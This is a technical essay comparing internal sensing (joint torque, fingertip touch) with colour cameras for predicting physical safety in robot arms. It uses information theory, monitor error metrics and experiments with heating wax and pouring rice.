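# Internal sensing versus vision alone for predicting safety in robots

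## The sensors, the predictions and the argument for internal sensing

Safety prediction in robotics means estimating, in advance or in real time, whether a robot's state or planned action breaks a physical limit or causes harm, such as a crushed cup, a burnt hand, a fall or a collision. Most robots that learn from data rely on ordinary colour cameras (RGB vision), and many also have sensors that measure their own joints, motors and points of contact. Researchers disagree about whether a system that predicts danger needs those body measurements or whether images are enough.

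When a robot arm holds an opaque bottle above a plate, a camera records the bottle's shape, label and position, the plate, and the gripper's pose. It doesn't record how much liquid the bottle contains, and it records little about how hard the fingers squeeze. Encoders measure the angle of each joint, from which software computes the gripper's position and speed. Torque sensors measure the twisting load at each joint, which is greater when the bottle is full than when it is empty. A pressure-sensitive pad on a fingertip measures the squeeze and the sideways drag that comes just before a slip.

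A commercial arm can provide several of these readings as standard. Franka Robotics' *Robot State*, the maker's documentation for a seven-jointed arm, lists measured position, velocity and torque for every joint, an estimate of the torque from outside forces, and flags for contact and collision. For the bottle, it lacks a measured load mass and fingertip pressure. The user enters the load's mass, so the arm does not weigh what it holds unless someone writes software to work the mass out. Measuring fingertip pressure takes separate hardware.

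### What counts as internal

Internal sensing is proprioception and contact sensing together. Proprioception is a robot's measurement of its own joint positions and velocities, motor currents or torques, acceleration and tilt. Contact sensing measures touch and force. According to EE World, an electronics trade publication, the two usual kinds of contact hardware are skins made of small pressure-sensitive cells and six-axis sensors that measure three forces and three torques, typically at the wrist. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Physical AI* that a wrist sensor measures the total load on the hand but, unlike a tactile skin, cannot locate a contact on a particular finger.

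Depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in view, and thermal cameras, which measure radiated heat, belong to neither group. They are outside sensors because they measure the surroundings. If a thermal camera improves a monitor, the colour images lacked some useful information, but the result doesn't show whether joint torque or touch would have supplied it.

In this field, "internal" can also refer to the neural network driving the robot, whereas internal sensing concerns the robot's body. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure monitor that reads the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. On one of the three networks tested, it raised half as many false alarms as a monitor given the raw activations. *ActProbe* (2026) also sorts failure detectors by whether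 they use a network's "internal features". If a network's only inputs are images and an instruction, its features are computed from those alone, so a monitor that reads them gains no measurement of the bottle's weight.

### Models, monitors and filters

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. It might be given a photograph of the arm and asked whether the bottle looks secure. A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns images and an instruction such as "pour the oil" into robot movements. A world model is trained to predict what the robot will observe after an action, for instance the next second of video if the wrist tilts ten degrees.

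A safety monitor watches a robot and outputs a warning or a probability of an unsafe event. Engineers can build one from any of these models or from a simple threshold. An example in the Franka Robotics documentation prints a contact warning whenever the combined size of the estimated external torques exceeds 5 newton-metres. A safety filter can also replace the robot's planned action with a safer one. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety filter into a monitor, a fallback policy that keeps the robot safe, and a rule for when the fallback takes over.

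Their tutorial also gives an exact meaning to "safe". Let *x* be the robot's state and let *l*(*x*) be its margin from failure, negative once a limit is broken. The safety value of a state is

V(x) = sup over controls of [ min over future times τ of l(x(τ)) ]

V(x) is the robot's smallest margin from failure, starting from state x, under the best possible sequence of commands. The state is safe if V(x) is zero or more. This is stricter than requiring the robot to break no limit now, since an arm can be inside its permitted workspace but already moving too fast to stop at the edge.

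The formula takes *x* as known. If the grip on the bottle is part of *x* and no sensor measures it, the filter computes its guarantee for a state the robot may not be in. This is an estimation gap, which means that the available observations do not reveal whether the present state is unsafe. In a prediction gap, the observations show a failure once it occurs but are not enough to predict it reliably. For example, video clearly shows a bottle on the floor, but the frames from a second earlier may show no sign that it was about to fall. An extra sensor can close one of these gaps without closing the other.

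### Three jobs for a sensor

A sensor can help a robot choose its actions, warn of danger, or label afterwards what was unsafe. Much of the published evidence is about choosing actions, and it transfers poorly to warning of danger.

The experiments in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) removed the body-state input from policies trained on human demonstrations and gave them two wide-angle wrist cameras. Average success rose from 0% to 85% in tests at new heights and from 6% to 64% in tests with horizontal shifts, because the original policies had relied on the state input and overfitted to the training trajectories. These results measure how well the policies moved the arm, so they leave open whether a monitor watching the same arm would need joint torque to detect a jam.

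*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) simulated 2,940 episodes of a robot sharing rooms with a person. The vision-language models under test had camera views but no joint data to base their warnings on, while the correct answers came from the simulator's record of contact. Labels made from video instead can miss violations, since, as Gao and colleagues note, a learned judge cannot detect a force violation that the recording does not show. A camera-only monitor that misses the same violations is not penalised for them, so it looks safer than it is.

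A training-only sensor also provides data for training a model, but the robot works without it. Researchers test what a sensor contributes by running an ablation, an experiment that removes one input or component and measures the change. The result holds for the task they tested and may not hold for others.

### Physical safety and appropriate action

If the bottle contains bleach and the plate holds someone's dinner, pouring is dangerous even when the arm moves smoothly and keeps every force and speed within limits. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes physical contact safety, which concerns limits on force, impulse, velocity and region of contact, from semantic safety, which concerns whether the plan was appropriate and harmless in its context. A semantically safe plan can still end in a damaging contact. Joint torque readings can't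 show that the bottle contains bleach, but a camera that captures the label might.

Physical safety does not seem largely solved for tasks that involve sustained contact, though some people who work on AI safety regard it that way. They believe existing controls already cap force and speed and prevent collisions, whatever model drives the robot, and that the neglected problem is the model's judgement. Zhang and colleagues partly support this view. In the systems they survey, compliant controllers and safety filters beneath the model limit the contact forces. But they also call safety in contact-rich tasks an open challenge. The equations of motion change abruptly when a contact goes from sticking to sliding, and a mathematical guarantee that covers one condition often fails in the other. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) describes a run that completed its task but produced an excessive contact force,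 which was over within a single control step.

Even where the view is right, it doesn't support using cameras alone. Some robots limit force through their mechanical design, but a controller that actively holds force below a limit has to measure or estimate that force. In that case the lower layer already uses internal sensing, and the remaining dispute is whether the learned predictor above it needs the same signals.

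### Counting a monitor's mistakes

A false safe is an unsafe case that the monitor classifies as safe, and a false alarm is a safe case that it classifies as unsafe. The counts below are an invented example for a monitor that classifies 1,000 arm movements.

| | Monitor warns | Monitor gives no warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement was unsafe | 40 | 10 (false safes) | 50 |
| Movement was safe | 60 (false alarms) | 890 | 950 |

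The monitor is right 93% of the time, which sounds good until one notices that a monitor that never warned would be right 95% of the time. This is why researchers prefer the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of warnings that were correct (40 of 100), with recall, the share of unsafe cases that drew a warning (40 of 50):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / 1.2 ≈ 0.53

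F1 also has a weakness for safety work, because it weighs missed unsafe movements and false alarms equally. A monitor that caught only 32 of the 50 unsafe movements, with 38 false alarms, would also score 0.53, but it would miss 18 unsafe movements, compared with 10 for the first monitor. With more than two classes, researchers often report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each class.

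False-alarm rates depend heavily on which safe cases the testers include. Wang, Xu and Huang measured theirs on near misses, clips in which the robot and a person were less than 1.5 metres apart but did not touch. Near misses are a harder test than an empty room, so false-alarm rates from the two are not comparable.

These counts leave out warning time, the interval between the alarm and the unsafe event, which must be long enough for the robot to respond. If the arm takes 0.3 seconds to steady the bottle, a correct alarm 0.1 seconds before the slip comes too late to prevent it. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) criticises the common practice of evaluating detectors by AUROC at fixed moments in the run without checking that the alarm came before the failure began. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failing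 run gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen successful one. False alarms are also harder to count when the robot responds to them. If the bottle then never slips, the alarm was not necessarily false, because the response may have prevented the slip.

### The argument in five premises

The case for giving a safety predictor internal sensors rests on five claims.

1. Some unsafe states look the same as safe ones.
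2. Internal sensors measure the quantity that the images lack.
3. They measure it early enough to act on.
4. Learned predictors use the added signal.
5. Nothing cheaper does as well.

The argument requires all five claims to hold together for a particular hazard. Advocates of vision alone deny that the dangerous states look like the safe ones, deny that learned predictors use the extra signal, or argue that a cheaper remedy would work. They seldom dispute that a torque sensor measures torque, or that it does so quickly.

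*Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) explains the look-alike claim with Newton's second law, F = ma, where touch supplies the force and vision supplies only the motion, from which force must be inferred. When two fingers hold a bottle still, its acceleration is zero whether they press with 5 newtons or 50, because their forces cancel. A secure grip therefore cannot be distinguished from a crushing one by motion alone. People have the same limit and, with numbed fingertips, pick up some objects with badly scaled force and drop others, even when they can plainly see their hand.

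Supporters of vision alone can reply that force has visible effects other than motion. Soft things deform, and hands change shape as they press. *EgoPHI* (2026) estimates contact and force from colour images taken from the wearer's viewpoint, and extends earlier work on flat surfaces to rigid and jointed objects. How well this works probably depends on the material, since a rigid, opaque bottle shows few such effects.

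Internal sensors do not always measure the quantity that vision misses. Torque does not reveal a burn hazard, for example, because a hot plate weighs the same as a cold one. Internal sensors also do not always give a warning in time. A touch sensor can detect that a grip is starting to fail while the robot can still tighten it, but it detects a collision with a person's hand only after contact has begun.

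How well a learned system uses an added signal depends on how engineers connect it. Gao and colleagues report results for ForceVLA, a VLA model with a wrist force sensor. Its average success on five contact-rich tasks was 37.3% without force, 40.2% when its designers appended the force reading to the proprioceptive input, and 60.5% when a dedicated module merged force with the visual features. Timing inside the model also matters. Touch added little to another policy that committed to a whole sequence of movements before using the next reading. These results measure task success, and a monitor could behave differently.

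The two sides may come closest on the claim about cheaper remedies. A second camera, a slower pour or a kitchen scale under the bottle might each remove the problem. *NoContactNoWorries* (2026) estimates contact for a robot hand without touch sensors, using colour and depth images together with the measured and commanded joint positions. This weakens the case for tactile skin, but the method still depends on proprioception, which most arms already have. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) replaces a camera with touch instead. On three contact-rich tasks, policies with touch and no wrist camera succeeded more often than policies with a wrist camera and no touch, and the difference was statistically significant on two of them. The tests used one robot, one type of tactile sensor and one training run, and they measured task completion but not missed dangers.

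## When images cannot separate safe from unsafe

The argument for internal sensing starts from the claim that unsafe states can look the same as safe ones, which is true of only some hazards. Let Y label a state or planned movement as safe or unsafe. Let V be everything the robot's colour cameras have recorded so far, and S the readings of some other sensor over the same period. Y is observable from V if no recording is compatible with both labels. It is unobservable if every recording is as likely in safe cases as in unsafe ones, so that the images don't change the probability of danger. For most hazards, the images change this probability without determining the label.

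A designer can check whether images are enough to detect a hazard by looking for a safe case that could produce the same images as an unsafe one. If such a case exists, the next step is to identify which sensor would give different readings for the two.

| Hazard | Two cases that can look the same | Reading that differs |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden weight | A full and an empty opaque bottle, both upright and still | Joint torque |
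| Grip force | A rigid cup under 5 newtons of squeeze and under 50 | Fingertip pressure |
| Heat | An iron pan at 60°C and at 200°C | Infrared image |
| Joint strain | An arm resting against a fixed stop and an arm pushing hard against it | Motor current or joint torque |
| Contact behind an object | A gripper one millimetre from a hidden pipe and a gripper touching it | Sensing skin, or joint torque if the contact is firm |

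Heat is the only hazard here that calls for an external sensor. Internal sensing works for the hidden pipe, but a second camera on the far side might also work. A camera above an open bottle might show the liquid. The case for internal sensors is strongest for grip force and joint strain, because no camera angle reveals a force that doesn't move or bend anything.

The pairs are also idealised. A heavy bottle may make the arm sag slightly, and a hot pan may smoke. Such clues make the label partly observable, and the important question is then how much uncertainty about the label remains after seeing the images.

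### The present state and the next second

An estimation gap concerns the present state, whereas a prediction gap concerns what happens next. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) builds an estimation gap into a simulation. A small vehicle drives around a plane with a circular hot plate on it. The vehicle warms up on the plate and cools down off it, and it fails if its heat, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.8. Infrared images show the heat as brightness, but colour images don't show that the vehicle has burnt until it leaves the plate. Kim and colleagues trained one safety filter on colour images and another on colour and infrared together, then started the vehicle cold and stationary on the plate. The filter with infrared moved the vehicle off the plate in time. The colour-only filter kept it there until it overheated, because failure had appeared in that filter's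 training images only when the vehicle left the plate.

Images of an upright opaque bottle don't show whether it is full or empty, so a monitor that relies on them cannot predict whether it will spill when the robot tilts its wrist. Either way, the bottle is safe while upright, and a camera will clearly show a spill once it happens. The gap is therefore in prediction, and a test of whether a monitor recognises finished accidents would miss it.

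Sensors cannot fix every prediction failure. For example, if a passer-by is going to knock the robot's arm in two seconds, the robot cannot predict it from current torque or touch readings.

### What earlier frames can restore

An arm near the edge of its workspace may be safe at rest and unsafe in motion. A single frame cannot separate these cases because it does not show speed. Adding a second frame usually solves the problem, since velocity is roughly the change in position divided by the time between frames. A monitor that examines one image at a time therefore misses speed information that the camera could provide.

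If someone filled the bottle before recording began and the arm has held it upright and steady ever since, a full bottle and an empty one produce the same video, however long it lasts. Extra frames help only if the hidden quantity has changed something visible during the recording. A small trial tilt might bring liquid to the neck, but that is a new observation and carries some risk.

How well a robot can estimate heat from images depends on whether it can tell the starting temperature. A video of the simulated vehicle shows how long it has spent on the plate, and therefore roughly how much its heat has risen, but not its starting heat, which Kim and colleagues drew at random. Similarly, a robot that has watched a pan since it came out of the cupboard can estimate its temperature from the time on the stove, but one that has just entered the kitchen has much less information.

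### How much a sensor adds

Information theory puts a number on what the images leave open. The entropy of the label, in bits, is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

It is 1 bit when safe and unsafe are equally likely, and about 0.29 bits when 5% of cases are unsafe. H(Y|V) is the average uncertainty that remains once the images are known. The information that the images carry about safety is the difference:

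I(Y;V) = H(Y) − H(Y|V)

The label is observable when H(Y|V) is zero, and unobservable when I(Y;V) is zero. With another sensor, the total information splits according to the chain rule:

I(Y;V,S) = I(Y;V) + I(Y;S|V)

The last term, the conditional mutual information, measures how much information S adds about Y when the robot already has the images. It can be larger or smaller than I(Y;S), which measures how much information S would provide to a robot without a camera.

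If the camera shows a joint's angle perfectly and that angle alone determines whether the arm is unsafe, a joint encoder S adds no information about the safety label Y, at least while the camera works. When the two labels are equally likely, I(Y;S) is 1 bit, but I(Y;S|V) is 0 because the image V already shows the angle.

Suppose a robot is turning a bolt that is already tight, and tightening it further would strip the thread. Half of the bolts have right-handed threads and half have left-handed ones. The robot turns clockwise half of the time, regardless of the thread. A still image shows the marking that identifies the thread, and a joint sensor measures the direction of turn. Turning clockwise is dangerous for a right-handed bolt and harmless for a left-handed one, and turning anticlockwise is the reverse. Knowing only the thread or only the direction leaves the probability of danger at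 50%, so I(Y;V) and I(Y;S) are both zero. Knowing both determines whether the turn is dangerous, so I(Y;S|V) is 1 bit. This is the exclusive-or function, which *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) treats as the canonical example of synergy, information available only from the sources in combination.

Pouring is a less extreme case. Suppose a spill happens exactly when the bottle is full and the wrist is tilted, each with probability 0.5 and independent of the other. The camera shows the tilt, and joint torque indicates the weight. H(Y) is 0.81 bits. Torque provides 0.31 bits by itself but adds 0.5 bits when combined with the images, so testing torque alone would understate its contribution.

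Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, estimate how much of the information about a label is redundant between two sources, unique to one of them, or synergistic. These quantities, as *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data* (2023) sets out, add up as follows:

I(Y;S) = redundancy + information unique to S

I(Y;S|V) = information unique to S + synergy

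Ranking sensors by I(Y;S) therefore counts information the camera already provides and misses synergy, the information a sensor provides only in combination with the camera. Synergy was also the kind of information that Liang and colleagues' trained networks captured least well, so a sensor can add information that a network fails to use.

### Estimating the information from data

Nobody knows the true probabilities behind a kitchen robot's images, so researchers estimate the information with a probe. This is a classifier, often a simple one, that they train to predict the label from the images or from a network's summary of them. Let q(y|v) be the probability that the probe gives to label y after image v. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(y|v) for the true labels, so it grows when the probe gives the truth a low probability. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic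 Probing for Linguistic Structure*, derive the key relation, in their case for language models:

cross-entropy = H(Y|V) + estimation error

The error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the probe's probabilities from the true ones, and it is never negative. It follows that

I(Y;V) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy

With the variational lower bound, a weak probe gives a lower estimate for the same images because its error is larger. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best probe they can train, although many prefer simple ones.

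A probe with poorly calibrated confidence can underestimate the available information without being less accurate. Suppose the two labels are equally likely and a visible clue is right 95% of the time, so the clue provides 0.71 bits of information about the label. A probe that uses the clue to predict the label with 95% confidence recovers all 0.71 bits. If it makes the same predictions with 80% confidence, the estimate falls to 0.58 bits, and with 99.9% confidence it falls to 0.50.

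Kim and colleagues therefore corrected their probe's confidence on separate data before using it. For the simulated vehicle, they froze each world model's image encoder and trained a linear probe on 3,200 new runs, with 400 more for calibration and 400 for evaluation. The bound was 18% of H(Y) for colour images, 91% for infrared and 90% for both together. Since adding images cannot remove information, the small drop from 91% to 90% must be estimation error. The colour probe still classified 86% of cases correctly, but much of that accuracy came from the fact that most states were safe.

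Estimating I(Y;S|V) takes two probes, one with the images and one with the images and the sensor. Researchers subtract the second cross-entropy from the first. The result is no longer a lower bound, because the two errors enter with opposite signs:

estimate = I(Y;S|V) + error of the images-only probe − error of the combined probe

A poor images-only probe inflates the estimate of how much a sensor adds, while a poor combined probe lowers it. The estimate can even be negative, as Pimentel and colleagues point out, although the true quantity never is. The quality of the vision baseline can therefore decide a dispute about whether touch or torque sensing is worth having, because almost any informative sensor can appear useful when compared with a badly trained camera model.

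### Why processing cannot fill the gap

If a network computes a summary Z from the images alone, then

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;V)

If the images carry no information about the fill, neither does anything computed from them, including a VLM's description of the scene or a world model's predicted video of the next second. This is the data-processing inequality. Using a sensor only during training doesn't remove this limit. Kim and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct infrared images from colour input, and they accept that this adds no information to the colour images, although it can change how the model uses them.

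The inequality does not account for how hard the information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It contains all the information in the plain text, but a reader without the computing power to decrypt it learns nothing. They define usable information relative to a family of models and show that processing can increase it. Similarly, the faint sag of an arm under a full bottle may be present in the pixels but usable only after a network has learned to track it. A probe may therefore score badly because the images lack the information or because the probe cannot extract it. A better vision model could fix the second problem without a new sensor.

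### What the missing information costs

Consider a robot that upends empty bottles for recycling. Each opaque bottle is full with probability 0.5, and pouring spills only if the bottle is full. A spill costs 10, and a needless refusal to pour from an empty bottle costs 1. The images carry no information about the fill. A weight sensor is right 95% of the time, for full and empty bottles alike, which leaves an uncertainty of

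−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

The sensor therefore supplies about 0.71 of the 1 bit that the robot needs. If the robot follows the sensor, its average loss per bottle is 0.5 × 0.05 × 10 for spills plus 0.5 × 0.05 × 1 for needless refusals, or 0.275.

| Policy | Spills per 1,000 bottles | Needless refusals per 1,000 | Average cost per bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pour | 500 | 0 | 5.00 |
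| Always refuse | 0 | 500 | 0.50 |
| Follow a sensor that is right 95% of the time | 25 | 25 | 0.275 |
| Follow a sensor that is right 90% of the time | 50 | 50 | 0.55 |

Without a weight sensor, the best available policy is to refuse every bottle, and a larger network would not change that. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) proves an upper bound on average reward that holds for every policy, however much computing power it has. One question that motivated the paper was whether relying only on cameras limits how low a car's collision rate can go. For a single decision, the bound depends on how much information the sensor carries about the state and on the best reward available without the sensor. When the sensor carries no information, the bound equals the reward available without it. For these bottles, no vision-only system can therefore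 bring the average cost below 0.5.

Nevertheless, the vision-only robot never spills, whereas the robot with the sensor spills 25 times per 1,000 bottles. An evaluation that counted only accidents would rank the vision-only robot higher and miss the work lost when it refused 500 empty bottles. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in their rice-pouring experiment, where a colour-only filter limited spills by refusing pours, including most of the harmless ones.

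Refusing to act works only where standing still is safe. On the simulated hot plate, the vehicle burned because it stayed put. A robot that freezes while holding a pan over a flame has the same problem. In such cases, a missing measurement can still lead to an accident.

The sensor that is right 90% of the time supplies 0.53 bits, more than half of what the robot needs, yet following it leads to a higher expected loss than always refusing. When it reads "empty", the chance of a spill is still 10%, so the expected loss is 1.0 for pouring and 0.9 for refusing. Pouring is the better choice only if the probability that the bottle is full is below 1/11, or about 9%. The number of bits a sensor supplies is therefore a poor guide to its practical value. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, construct a case in which the signal that leaves less uncertainty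 about the state leads to worse decisions, with an expected utility of 3/8 rather than 1/2. Much of that signal's extra information is about a state in which the choice of action makes no difference.

### An ideal decision-maker and a trained network

An ideal decision-maker would ignore the 90% sensor and lose nothing by having it. David Blackwell proved the general result in the early 1950s. As Rauh and colleagues state it, one signal is at least as good as another for every decision problem exactly when the other is a garbling of it, meaning a version that someone could produce by randomly scrambling the first signal without knowing more about the state. Images alone are a garbling of images plus a sensor reading, because discarding the reading leaves only the images. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) lists this comparison among the intuitive cases that any ranking of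 signals should respect. An extra signal therefore never hurts an ideal decision-maker, whatever the probabilities and the consequences of each decision.

The theorem assumes that the decision-maker knows how the readings relate to the state and chooses the best action for every combination of readings. It also leaves out the price of the sensor and the time needed to read it. A trained network has only estimated how readings relate to danger, from a finite sample that may not match the place where the robot works. After training, it applies a fixed rule, which may not give the best action for a given reading.

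*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) shows that more informative data can make a fixed rule, such as a frozen prediction model, perform worse. If a rule acts on the correct probability of each state, more information is guaranteed not to worsen its performance only if its expected loss is a concave function of that probability, meaning the function's graph never dips below a line segment joining two of its points.

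A natural default threshold of 0.5 breaks this condition. With this setting, the monitor blocks pouring when the probability of a full bottle is at least 0.5 and allows it otherwise. With images alone, the probability stays at 0.5, so the monitor blocks every pour, for an average loss of 0.5. Adding the 90% sensor changes the probability to either 0.1 or 0.9. The monitor now allows pouring at 0.1, which raises the average loss to 0.55 even though the probabilities are correct. Lowering the threshold to 1/11 prevents this increase.

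Many networks can in principle ignore an unhelpful input by setting its weights to zero. Xu and colleagues call this property optional ignorance. It ensures that the best model in a family predicts no worse with an added input than without it, but training on limited data does not always produce that model. It evidently did not for the robot-arm policies that succeeded more often once researchers removed their body-state input.

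## Two cooking experiments with and without an extra sensor

The study behind the hot-plate simulation, *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025; given this title in October 2026), also had a real Franka arm heat a pan of wax and pour rice from an opaque bottle. For each task, it compared a safety filter that had only a colour camera with one that also had a second sensor, which was a thermal camera for the wax and a touch-sensitive fingertip for the rice. The trials measured what each filter did when the robot was about to cause an accident, which experiments on task success do not measure.

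### How the filter works

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced this kind of filter for hazards that engineers cannot easily express as a distance between known shapes. In the wax task, the filter works in five steps.

1. An encoder compresses recent images and actions into the latent state *z*, a list of 544 numbers.
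2. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state, *z′*, from *z* and a proposed action. The software can then try out a series of movements without moving the arm.
3. A classifier gives each latent state a safety score ℓ(*z*), which is positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones.
4. A value function V(*z*) estimates the lowest safety score ahead if the robot takes the best available actions from now on.
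5. The robot carries on with its task while V(*z*) is above a threshold, which was 0.3 for the wax. When V(*z*) falls to the threshold, a fallback policy takes over and chooses the actions that keep V as high as possible.

Leaving out a small discount on the distant future, the value function satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

The lowest score ahead is the smaller of the present score and the lowest score that follows the best next action. This is the safety value from the first section, computed from a learned score and predicted states instead of the true margin and real states. Any error in the classifier or the dynamics model therefore carries over into V and then into the fallback policy.

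Kim and colleagues had no simulator of melting wax, so they used reinforcement learning to train the value function and the fallback policy together on the dynamics model's predictions alone. Each practice run started from five recorded frames and continued for up to 16 predicted frames, or about five seconds at three frames per second. If the dynamics model was wrong about what happens when the arm lifts the pan, this stage of training would not correct it.

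### Avoiding the sight of failure

The simulated vehicle is the clearest example of how a missing measurement corrupts the fallback policy. To train the vehicle's filters, Kim and colleagues recorded 4,000 drives with random steering and acceleration. In colour images, an overheated vehicle looks burnt only after it leaves the plate, and it still looks burnt after it cools.

The value function V is the lowest classifier score in the predicted future. If the vehicle stays, the predicted images show an ordinary vehicle on a plate, and the classifier cannot identify which are failures. If it drives off, some predicted images show a burnt vehicle, which the classifier scores as unsafe. Staying therefore gets the higher value, and the fallback policy learns to stay. Infrared images reverse the ranking because the predicted heat gives staying the low score.

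A conventional test on recorded data would have given little warning of this. When Kim and colleagues asked both models to forecast 16 steps of recorded driving, each missed a failure in 1.2% of cases. The colour model gave more false alarms (8.9% against 3.5%), but a tester who cared mainly about missed danger would have rated them equal. The mismatch probably arose because the recordings came from random driving, which doesn't favour the states that the classifier overrates. Training a policy to maximise V pushes it towards those states.

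### Heating wax

In the wax task, the robot's ordinary program grips the pan and holds it over a hot plate. This would eventually overheat the wax, so the filter has to lift the pan in time. Kim and colleagues collected 180 trajectories by remote control, some safe and some unsafe, recording with a colour camera and a thermal camera at the same time. They counted a moment as unsafe when the thermal image was brighter than 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then ran each of three filters 20 times.

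| Filter | Cameras during training | Cameras at work | Trials in which it lifted the pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | Colour | Colour | 3 of 20 |
| Colour and thermal | Colour and thermal | Colour and thermal | 20 of 20 |
| Thermal in training only | Colour and thermal | Colour | 20 of 20 |

The colour-only filter failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials. The 95% confidence interval for its lift rate runs from 4% to 39%, and the same method gives about 80% to 100% for a filter that succeeds in all 20 trials. So luck in the individual trials doesn't explain the difference. The intervals don't account for luck in training, since the 20 trials all used the same trained filter. Kim and colleagues reported the best of the versions they saved during training, but they did this for every model, so the colour-only filter had the same advantage.

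The colour-only filter's main problem was that it lacked a useful response, not that it intervened too late. On average it intervened at a thermal brightness of 0.587, well below the limit, although its timing was erratic, with a spread of 0.303. The filter with the thermal camera intervened consistently just below 0.75. When Kim and colleagues examined the colour-only filter's forecasts of lifting the pan, the predicted images correctly showed the pan going up, but the classifier scored the result as a failure. The value function therefore penalised the one action that would have prevented the accident.

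Kim and colleagues attribute this to the colour model not having learned well how actions change the hidden temperature. A more specific explanation, which they did not test, is that the people steering the arm may have lifted the pan mostly when the wax was already hot. A model without temperature data could then learn to associate lifting with failure. More recordings of people lifting cool pans would help correct that, and would cost less than a thermal camera.

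A trial ended either when the robot lifted the pan safely or when the filter's classifier scored the state as unsafe. The colour-only classifier gave many false alarms, so the 17 trials without a lift (85%) may include some that ended before the wax was too hot.

The false alarms are easy to overlook in the published scores. On recorded wax runs, the colour model had an F1 score of 0.92 for the present state, compared with 0.999 for the model with both cameras. These scores treat the safe cases as the ones to find, and about 90% of cases were safe. Recalculating F1 for the unsafe cases from the same published counts gives a much larger difference.

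| Model and test on recorded runs | Missed failures, share of all cases | False alarms, share of all cases | F1 for unsafe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, present state | 0.0% | 13.1% | 0.61 |
| Colour and thermal, present state | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.99 |
| Colour, five-second forecast | 1.9% | 14.8% | 0.50 |
| Colour and thermal, five-second forecast | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.87 |

The thermal camera removed nearly all the false alarms but hardly changed the number of missed failures. On these recordings, then, the colour model was overcautious, and it became dangerous only when the fallback policy learned not to lift because of these false alarms.

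### Thermal images in training only

The third filter used a thermal camera during training but not in operation. Its encoder received only colour images, but its decoder, which reconstructs images from the latent state, had to produce both the colour image and the matching thermal one. The decoder could do this well only if the latent state included a running estimate of heat. Kim and colleagues wanted such a method because fitting a full set of sensors to every robot may not be feasible.

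As expected, the training added no information to the colour images. A linear probe on this model's colour encoder accounted for about 15% of the uncertainty about the safety label, about the same as for the plain colour model and far less than for thermal images. The model's forecasts still improved. It misclassified 9.8% of cases over five seconds, compared with 16.7% for the plain colour model and 2.4% for the model that kept its thermal camera.

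Knowing that the pan heats up on the plate and cools down off it can help a robot somewhat, even if the robot doesn't know the pan's current temperature. The thermal reconstruction taught the model this relationship, so it no longer predicted failure after a lift, and the fallback policy learned to lift. Deciding when to lift requires the actual temperature, and the filter did this less well than the one with the thermal camera. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier and at more variable temperatures.

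The lift rate does not count an early lift as a mistake. A filter that lifted the pan as soon as it touched the plate would also score 20 out of 20, but it would never melt any wax. Thermal images used only in training replaced the sensor for choosing the safe action, but not for timing it. Lifting early does little harm with a pan of wax, but it would be a bigger problem with meat that must reach a minimum temperature.

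Other work also suggests that information available only during training can help. In *PIGDreamer*, Huang gave a world model information during training that the agent lacked when it acted, and reported better safety and performance than existing safe reinforcement learning methods. That result supports the general method but doesn't show that a robot can estimate the temperature of wax from colour images.

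### Pouring rice

The second task is more relevant to internal sensing because the added sensor measures contact. The arm holds an opaque bottle that is either full of rice or empty, and a learned policy tries to pour. Kim and colleagues collected 650 trajectories with a GelSight sensor on the fingertip. The sensor uses a small camera behind a soft pad to record how the pad deforms, and a heavier bottle drags harder on the pad.

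Despite its name, the RGB-only model received the end-effector state (eight numbers that describe the robot's hand) and the planned actions as well as images. The comparison therefore tests the effect of adding contact sensing to vision and some proprioception. The two models had the same architecture, and the one without touch received zeros in place of the tactile input, so the difference in results does not come from a larger network.

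This filter has no value function. It works by checking each movement before the robot makes it:

- The pouring policy proposes 16 small steps, which take just over a second.
- The world model predicts eight frames of what would follow.
- A classifier gives each predicted frame a probability of a spill.
- If the highest of the eight probabilities is below a threshold, the robot carries out the first half of the movement and then plans again. Otherwise it holds still.

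During the forecast, the filter keeps the tactile reading fixed at its latest value. Kim and colleagues did this so that the prediction could not use later readings, which the robot would not yet have. The tactile reading therefore gives some information about the bottle's current state, and the model has to predict the effect of the planned tilt.

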